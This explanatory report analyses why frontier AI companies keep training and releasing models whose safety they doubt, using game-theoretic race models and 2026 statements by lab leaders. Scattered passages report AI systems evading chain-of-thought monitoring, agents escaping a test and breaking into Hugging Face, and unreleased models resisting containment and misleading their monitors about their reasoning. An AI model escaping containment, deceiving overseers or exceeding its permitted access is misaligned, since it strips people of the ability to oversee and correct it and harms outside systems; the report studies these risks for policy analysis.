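# Why AI developers keep deploying systems whose safety they doubt: coordination failure, career risk and boom-and-bust explanations

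## What developers doubt, and why their conduct needs explaining

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, known in the industry as frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lead the field, and Google DeepMind competes with both. During 2026, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that such systems could escape human control, and several said that they could kill everyone. Both companies kept training and releasing them. Deploying under doubt means training or releasing a system while believing that it may be unsafe, whether or not the developer says so publicly. Economists and game theorists have long studied similar behavior, such as states continuing arms races and investors staying in bubbles they distrust, and most explanations of the AI companies' conduct borrow from that work.

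### What they said in 2026

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people would consider right, and monitoring means checking whether it does. OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki gave several reasons why this method is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. The company has to supervise those messages, and supervision can teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

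Pachocki did not conclude that OpenAI should stop. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for AI that can defend against other AI. He also wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

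Two days later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, another research lead there, who said that more senior people are generally more concerned.

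Figures like Hubinger's had circulated for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, Elon Musk's upper estimate of 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These are personal judgements about different events, and they are not based on a record of past cases. Axios noted that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty. The exact number hardly matters for the puzzle, because even a tenth of Hubinger's figure would be far more risk than anyone accepts from an aircraft or a drug.

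In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named two developments that had changed his mind. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other development was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

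By late November, the doubt extended to unreleased models. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who knew of the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models were hard and sometimes impossible to contain in tests, and some misled their human monitors about their reasoning. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many employees hold these doubts. But Amodei confirmed part of the report within a week, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

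Not everyone in the field was growing more afraid. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* described a safety researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job because he thought current methods would be enough. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Critics suspect that companies issue warnings to raise their valuations and invite rules that only large firms can afford. But Coxon maintained that executives soften their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. His resignation is some evidence that he believes this, but much weaker evidence that he is right about the executives.

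### What the companies did

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before Pachocki's essay. The model outperforms earlier ones and is also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Pachocki called it significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims can be true, but the first casts some doubt on the second, because OpenAI judges alignment partly by reading a chain of thought that it trusts less and less. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies then calling for a slower pace had named a model it would delay.

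On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Yet in about the same week it added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a spokesperson promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks.

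So the companies acted on their doubts by pausing for weeks at a time, and then carried on. An explanation has to account for the pauses as well as the releases. It also has to cover training, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

David Sacks, who helps lead President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI in a post on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted. He wrote that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models scare them, they can slow down without anyone's permission. Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had given the standard reply five days earlier, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.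 He said America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The explanations begin to differ over whether a company can stop alone and what it would achieve by stopping.

### The explanations, and the doubts they fit

According to theories of coordination failure, each firm would accept a slower pace if the others did, but expects that if it slowed alone, it would lose and most of the danger would remain. In theories of career risk and reputational herding, individuals go along with everyone else because they would share the blame for a mistake, whereas anyone who stopped alone and turned out to be wrong would suffer for it personally. According to the boom-and-bust account, people stay in a boom they think is unsound because they gain by staying until the others leave, and nobody knows when that will be. According to the rival explanation, there isn't much of a puzzle, because developers'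 doubts are not strong enough to make them stop, and they think continuing is better than the alternatives.

Which explanation is plausible depends on what developers doubt. They can doubt that a product works, that the investment will pay off, that a system is safe for its users, or that humanity will survive the technology. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish these doubts, but a person can have one without the others.

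Pachocki and Hubinger fear AI more as its abilities grow. Sellers ordinarily have a different worry, that their product won't work, and the harm if it doesn't is mostly a lost customer. Herding can explain why a manager with that ordinary doubt buys or launches a tool he privately thinks useless, if every competitor has one.

Boom-and-bust theories address doubts about whether the investment will pay off, and herding theories apply to these doubts as well. An investor may think AI companies are overpriced and still hold their shares, planning to sell before the crash. This plan makes sense only if the investor can enjoy the money afterward. That is possible after a stock market crash but not after human extinction, so a theory of bubbles cannot simply be extended to doubts about safety.

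If a firm releases a system that is unsafe for users, much of the harm falls on the firm itself, because customers leave and victims sue. Sacks made this point when he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic face large product liability and that buyers already punish unpredictable models. A firm that doubts its system is safe for users therefore has its own reason to hold back, whatever its rivals do, and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this. Competition still pushes firms to release, since they lose sales by delaying.

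Doubt that humanity can survive the technology differs from the other doubts, because a company that declines to build a dangerous system is still in danger if a competitor builds it. By holding back, the company loses its position and becomes only partly safer, so theories of coordination failure apply to this doubt more than to any other. The rival explanation also applies, because much of the stated fear concerns systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger called the risk from present models "low", as GDN Online reported, and worried about later ones that improve themselves. Someone with that view can release today's model without contradicting himself, but this does not explain why his company goes on to build the next one.

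Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends continued development by calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Amodei evidently holds both the coordination argument about authoritarian states and the belief that safe AI is possible, which belongs to the rival explanation.

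### Who decides

Deployment decisions at AI labs involve at least four kinds of decision-maker, and an explanation that holds for one may not hold for another.

The company chooses what to train and when to release it, and it answers to customers, courts and competitors. Game theory usually treats the company as one player, but the executives who act for it have their own jobs and reputations to lose, so a pause that would be good for the company could still be bad for the executive who orders it. Reports conflict on how much executives doubt the safety of their systems. Marks said that the more senior people are more concerned, whereas several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Both are insiders' impressions, and both may be accurate if the senior researchers Marks works with are not the executives the employees had in mind.

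Employees can refuse a task, speak out, sign an open letter such as July's *Pacing the Frontier*, or resign, but they seldom decide whether a system is released. If one engineer leaves, the company hires another. Employees may therefore stay for reasons that have little to do with the race between firms, and some may stay or join to reduce the danger. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

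Investors supply the money and can usually leave fastest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Anthropic named "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering, so buyers had been warned. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the phrase alone does not show how likely anyone at Anthropic thought those risks were. On the morning of Mills's report, the shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The price alone doesn't show why shareholders sold, and even those who sold because of the report may have feared either a catastrophe or just a delayed product.

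### Two games

Much of the argument about companies depends on which of two simple games they are playing. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each side's result also depends on what the other side does. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own, though the result may be good for nobody.

Suppose firms A and B each choose between restraint and racing. In the tables, A's payoff comes first and B's second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented for illustration.

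Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is A's best choice either way, and the same holds for B. In the only equilibrium, both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. An unenforced promise does not help, because a firm that expects the other to keep its word does best by breaking its own.

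If the payoff for racing ahead of a restrained rival falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the winner fears what it will have built, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

Stag hunt:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
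| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to hold back if B does, but still does best to race if B races. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back then gives A an average payoff of 3p, and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is above one half. Two firms that both want to stop may still race if neither is confident enough that the other will stop.

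If both firms race in either game, the result is a coordination failure, meaning that all the players would prefer another outcome they could reach by acting together. Pachocki came close to describing one when he wrote that OpenAI pursues self-improving AI to stay at the frontier, but declined in the same passage to call a great acceleration the right collective choice.

The remedies differ, however. A prisoner's dilemma requires someone to change the payoffs, for example with a law that punishes racing, while in a stag hunt it can be enough for each firm to see what the other is doing. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). A firm in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would have no use for that knowledge, since it would race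 either way. If OpenAI meant the complaint, it sees itself in something closer to a stag hunt.

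## How much doubt turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

If a firm has enough doubt about the safety of what it is building, it no longer wants to race past a rival that holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. In an August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher worked out how much doubt this takes.

### The threshold

Two sides, which can be firms or countries, each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. If somebody builds it and it is aligned, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W, because the winner uses its system to take things from the loser. With probability q, the winner's system is misaligned and both sides get D, a large negative number. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. In this model, the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so only the winner's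 system matters.

One side's average payoffs are then:

- Both pause: 0
- It races alone: (1 − q)W + qD
- Both race: qD, since the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- It pauses while the other side races: −(1 − q)W + qD

If the other side races, racing is better than pausing by (1 − q)W. D drops out of this comparison, because the danger is there whatever the side chooses. (In the game that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes, it drops out of the whole decision, so a larger catastrophe deters nobody.) If the other side pauses, racing alone is worse than pausing whenever (1 − q)W + qD is below 0, which rearranges to

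q > W / (W − D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below this threshold and a stag hunt, in which pausing together is an equilibrium, when q is above it. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad (D = −9W), and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

The author considers nine a conservative figure, since a misaligned superintelligence would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. A commenter objected that the winner might use all reachable resources for its own values, so W could be as large as the catastrophe. The commenter doubted that real decision-makers think in those terms, but added that some may hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death. For someone with that hope, a joint pause is worth less than 0. If it is worth −W/2 to each side, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%.

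Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, and the author concludes that, on the lab chiefs' own estimates, game theory should allow an agreement with China. But that also depends on how bad they think catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. For someone who thinks catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 20%, so a q of 15% still leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma.

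### How much trust a pause needs

Above the threshold, both sides racing is also still an equilibrium. The author acknowledges that the hard part is for each side to be sure the other won't race, and the same payoffs determine how sure it has to be.

Let p be the probability a firm assigns to its rival pausing. Racing gains the firm (1 − q)W whatever the rival does. It also creates a danger worth q|D|, where |D| is the size of D without its minus sign, but only if the rival would have paused. Otherwise the rival creates that danger anyway. Pausing is therefore better when

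p > (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

The table gives results for W = 1 and D = −9, calculated from the post's payoffs but not given in the post. The payoff from pausing together is 0 in every row.

| q | Racing alone | Both racing | Pausing alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | No chance is high enough |
| 10% | 0.00 | −0.90 | −1.80 | 100% |
| 15% | −0.50 | −1.35 | −2.20 | 63% |
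| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |
| 25% | −1.50 | −2.25 | −3.00 | 33% |

A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pause does better by racing until q reaches 2/11, or about 18%. So if q is between 10% and 18%, two firms can both want a joint pause and still race, because each gives the other only even odds of pausing. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" isn't quite the same quantity as q. If it were, and if a catastrophe were nine times as bad as winning is good, a one-in-three chance that rivals would pause would be enough for Anthropic to pause. A firm that keeps racing with those numbers must expect less restraint from its rivals, value winning more, or be in a situation this game doesn't describe.

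The post points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, but how much a firm must trust its rival before it will pause does. Suppose losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and everything else stays the same. A firm with q at 15% will then pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 77% likely to pause too, instead of 63%. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race, it races until q reaches 25%. Fear of losing can therefore keep two firms racing even when neither would want to race against a rival that had stopped.

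Some lab chiefs have described their own preferences. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma, while Amodei's fits either game. Neither answer was a commitment, though, and a chief executive risks little by favoring a pause that he doesn't expect.

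Fudenberg and Koh also find that the result depends on trust in a stationary version of their model. They define trust as each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. When trust is low, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to the end are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

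### Which equilibrium wins

Players who all prefer one equilibrium may still fail to choose it. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) illustrates this with a bet. A player wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both gain if both accept, but van Damme and Carlsson expect many people to hesitate even after talking to the other player. The hesitation is reasonable, because accepting loses money on average unless the other player is at least 90% likely to accept.

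John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed comparing equilibria by how risky they are. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. An equivalent method is to calculate what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the post's game at q = 15%, a firm loses 0.50 by leaving a joint pause and 0.85 by leaving a joint race. The products are 0.25 and 0.72, so racing is risk-dominant. At 20%, the losses are 1.00 and 0.80, so pausing is risk-dominant.

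The theory of global games explains why players might end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium even if neither starts out believing the other is equally likely to choose either action. In a global game, each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero.

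Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the reasoning with an investment example. Investing pays θ if both players invest and θ − 1 to a player who invests alone, while staying out pays 0. Investing is best whatever the other player does if θ is above 1, and staying out is best if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. But if each player has only a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, a player whose estimate is just above 0 knows that the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, and that the other stays out if it is below 0. The other player therefore has at most an even chance of investing, which is too low to make investing worthwhile when θ is near 0, so the first player stays out too. The same argument then applies to a player with a slightly higher estimate, and it can be repeated up to θ = ½. Similar reasoning,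 starting at 1 and working down, shows that players with estimates above ½ invest. Each player therefore invests only if the estimate is above ½, however small the errors are.

Firms' doubts about AI resemble this in one respect, because each company tests its own models and forms its own estimate of q. In the post's game with a ratio of nine, racing is always best when q is below 10%. The reasoning extends upwards from there and rules out pausing until q is about 18%. No similar reasoning extends downwards from high values of q, because pausing is never best against a racing rival unless misalignment is certain. Private information therefore rules out a pause at 15%. At 20% a pause is possible, but firms may still race because they expect each other to.

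More players make the problem harder. If a firm has to be 63% sure that all four rivals will hold back, and their decisions are independent, it must be about 89% sure of each. Theories that give the same answer for two players can also give different answers for more. In van Damme and Carlsson's many-player stag hunt, different ways of measuring risk select different equilibria.

Public information can help. Morris and Shin note that financial markets often react strongly to central bankers' announcements even when these contain little news. Traders care how other traders will respond, and when an announcement is public, each trader knows what the others have heard. This helps to create common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. By the same logic, Pachocki's essay could affect other laboratories more than a private warning with the same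 content would. Public statements can also spread pessimism. When Bessent said that China won't pause, he gave every American company a reason to expect racing and to think its competitors expected it too.

### Racing to be first without stopping the technology

In the post, holding back means not building superintelligence at all, but companies that talk about pacing usually mean building it more slowly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyze the choice of pace for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND. In their analysis, one of the countries is certain to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can substitute for human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Each country picks a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk.

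The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries pay a cost c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and when c is larger than the left-hand side, both countries going slowly is an equilibrium as well.

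Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating then gains a country 0.3 × 80, or 24, whatever the other does. If c is 20, both accelerate. If c is 30, they can also both hold to the baseline. As in the forum post, acceleration causes extra harm only if the rival would have held back, so when c is 30, a country does better by holding back only if it is more than 24/30, or 80%, sure that the other will too. For restraint to be risk-dominant, c has to be above 48, twice the gain from accelerating.

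Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each round and ordinary returns until then. If the countries stick to a fixed pace, whether restraint gets harder or easier as AGI approaches depends on which game they are playing. If c is 20 and the chance of AGI in a round is 10%, both countries keep to the baseline only if it earns each of them at least 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance it has to earn at least 4 more, so restraint gets harder. If c is 30, restraint can survive even when accelerating earns more in the meantime, by up to 0.67 per round at a 10% chance and up to 6 at a 50% chance. Restraint gets easier in this case because the catastrophe matters more relative to current income. In that second game, an AI company that loses customers by going slowly would find restraint hardest while the danger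 still seemed far away.

The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the risks alike. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation also needs common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify what the other side is doing. Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because winning it could bring war or loss of control. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), likewise found that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

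### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a front-runner and a laggard, rather than the equally strong sides considered so far. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk. The paper calls this a moratorium, but a paused state can still win under its formulas, so pausing is closer to going slowly with maximum safety. Pausing alone is therefore more attractive than in the forum post, because the careful state may still win with a safe system.

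Four situations are possible. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, either of these results is stable. In Subversion, which is new, the front-runner pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

In the paper's formulas, let a safe win be worth 1, a loss 0, and the harm from losing control C, and assume little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the states are level, both race when C is below about 1.6 and both pause when it is above about 8.9. Between those values, both racing and both pausing are stable. If the front-runner's lead is large enough that it wins 88% of the time when both behave alike, both race only when C is below about 1.4. The laggard races alone when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above that. With a lead this large,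 trust is no longer the obstacle to pausing, but if the front-runner pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to about 62%.

Sacks claims that the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission. This is plausible if they are far enough ahead of everyone else, but much less plausible for either company alone if the two are nearly level.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people take the risk more seriously. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted over 30,000 signatures, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is evidence that many people's estimates of q or C have risen, but not that C has risen relative to the value of winning, which governments and investors may also have revised upwards.

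### Whether going fast pays at all

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether racing is in a racer's own interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she distinguishes what people are doing from what their incentives favor. Chess champions may play chess with determination at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, cities may race their enemies to drag wooden horses through their gates, but a rival city doing this is a poor reason to join in when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

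Her earlier essay in Time listed several things that could change the game, including how much safer a slower pace is and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. The forum post leaves out the second, since q is the same whether one side races or both do. Suppose instead that q is 15% if one side races and higher if both do, because each cuts more corners. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side does better to pause even against a racing rival once q for a joint race exceeds about 24%. Above that level, racing is a mistake whatever the other side does, so neither side needs to trust the other to pause.

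So Grace's argument is strong if a second racer adds a lot of danger, but weak if the first racer is already likely to cause the catastrophe alone or if a careful competitor would make the world safer by winning. Each company can believe it is that careful competitor, in which case joining the race seems to reduce q.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion about states in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that even if AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, racing towards it gives rivals a reason to start a war before it arrives and leaves less time for safety research. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and point out that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

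### Secret breakout

The usual objection is that one side can agree to pause and then secretly carry on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the forum post, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be very unstable because "breakout" is too easy. He added that if Washington and Beijing took AI risk seriously, both would also see that falling months behind could be permanent. Hunter Ash, another writer quoted there, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if another country uses them. For those who fear AI, building superintelligence is the same as using it, so a country that has stopped can't retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

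Ash's 50% threshold assumes that catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, which in the post's game also makes it only as bad as losing to the rival. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than that has no reason to accept the threshold. Aschenbrenner's point about both governments waking up at once is a claim that W and |D| grow together. If they grow in proportion, the threshold does not change.

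When q is above the threshold, a rival with the same payoffs and the same estimate of q has no reason to break out of a pause, even secretly, because it expects to lose by racing alone. But suppose one side puts q at 15% and the other at 5%, and both consider catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. The optimist expects to gain half the value of winning by breaking out, so the pessimist has good reason to worry. A side also has to worry if it can't tell what the other believes. Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to break out and the fear that others will act on it, and the fear can end a pause even if the incentive isn't there.

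The breakout objection is therefore strongest when the two sides disagree about the danger or don't know each other's estimates of it. If they don't know each other's estimates, inspections would help because each side could watch what the other did. If they disagree, inspections must also deter the more optimistic side, which wants to cheat, by making it expect to be caught in time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines that harder problem with a model in which two countries gain from a joint pause but each would still like to advance secretly. An agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Deterrence gets harder over time because computing power keeps increasing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs fewer months to reach the level where the leader stopped, and the other has less time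 to respond. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. That time falls to 6.9 months by month 18.9 of the pause, after which deterrence is too expensive, and to 5.7 months after two years.

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both sides also carry out verified safety research, the pause can last until month 25.5. Gan chose the payoffs and the catastrophe risk for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. They do show that easy breakout can limit how long a pause lasts without making every pause impossible, and that whether a pause holds, and for how long, depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026)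 finds that hidden progress makes leaving more attractive to firms too, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Gan's model, both countries racing remains an equilibrium even when the cost of monitoring is low enough for an agreement, so each country still has to expect the other to cooperate.

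## Why firms may race even when reaching the goal has negative expected value

In ordinary business, a firm drops a project with negative expected value, meaning that its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average out to a loss. Dropping the project costs the firm nothing. But a company that leaves a race to superintelligence is still in danger if a rival carries on, so it has to compare racing with letting others race without it, which may be worse.

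### Joining or staying out

Suppose a rival that races alone brings a 20% chance of disaster. If a second firm joins, the chance rises to 25%, and each firm wins half the time if all goes well. Winning is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a disaster costs each firm 5. The second firm's average payoffs are then:

- Joining: 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.875
- Staying out: −0.20 × 5 = −1
- Nobody racing: 0

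The second firm does better by joining the race, even though it expects a loss and would much prefer that nobody raced. Its executives can warn that the technology is a bad bet for everyone, themselves included, and still serve the firm's interests by building it.

The overall outcome depends on how bad a disaster is. In the table, a firm that races alone always wins if there is no disaster.

| Cost of disaster | Racing alone | Both racing | Staying out while the other races | Stable result |
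|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.125 | −0.20 | Both race and expect to gain |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.375 | −0.60 | Both race and expect to lose |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.875 | −1.00 | Both race and expect to lose, or neither races |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.875 | −1.80 | Neither races |

At a cost of 3, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 5, they are in a stag hunt, as in the forum post's game when q is above its threshold. A firm should then stay out if it thinks its rival is more than about 38% likely to stay out too. Above a cost of 7.5, staying out is best whatever the rival does.

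The argument for joining therefore holds only if a rival will probably race anyway and one more racer adds little danger. Economists' models differ mainly in how much danger another racer adds.

### Trading safety for speed

Most of these models descend from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In this model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. A team's utility is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

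If the teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity (e) is total, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. The second team will then accept any risk of disaster for a chance to win. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. If e is 0.5, the second team will accept less risk, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.6.

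Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with total enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance is 67%. A team that doesn't know how its capability compares may be giving up safety for no gain, so it takes fewer risks. With five teams the figures are 80% and 83%, so adding teams also increases the danger.

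OpenAI complains that it can't see its rivals' safety standards. Knowing that a rival is being careful can make restraint easier. This differs from information about rivals' progress, which companies already reveal by publishing test scores and which makes restraint harder when it shows that a rival is close behind.

The model explains why teams skimp on safety, but its teams can't choose to leave the technology unbuilt, and their payoffs can't fall below zero. They also choose only once, so unlike the firms Fudenberg and Koh study, they can't react to a rival who stops.

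### The critical number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines when firms race at an expected loss. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

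They find a critical number of firms below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms still race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda gave the same reason that leads the second firm to join in the example.

The join-or-stay-out example can produce such a cutoff too, if each firm loses only 1 in a disaster and every further racer adds another 5 percentage points of risk. With two racers, each expects a payoff of 0.125. With three, each expects −0.07, so the race has become a losing bet, but no firm has a reason to leave because it would expect −0.25 if the other two kept racing.

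Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also lower the risk of doom when AGI arrives, but when there are more, it raises that risk. A likely reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to avoid doom, so it spends some of the extra resources on safety, whereas a firm that expects AGI to hurt it, whoever builds it, can improve its position mainly by winning. Limits on computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but they could reduce the risk at arrival in an industry with many firms and raise it in one with few. The theory doesn't establish which case describes today's industry, because the critical number depends on how large the prize and the danger are.

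Bueno de Mesquita uses the model to interpret AI companies' requests for regulation. Rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a firm can want them out of self-interest. That explains how a company can ask for limits while it keeps investing, but a company that wanted to shut out smaller rivals might make the same request.

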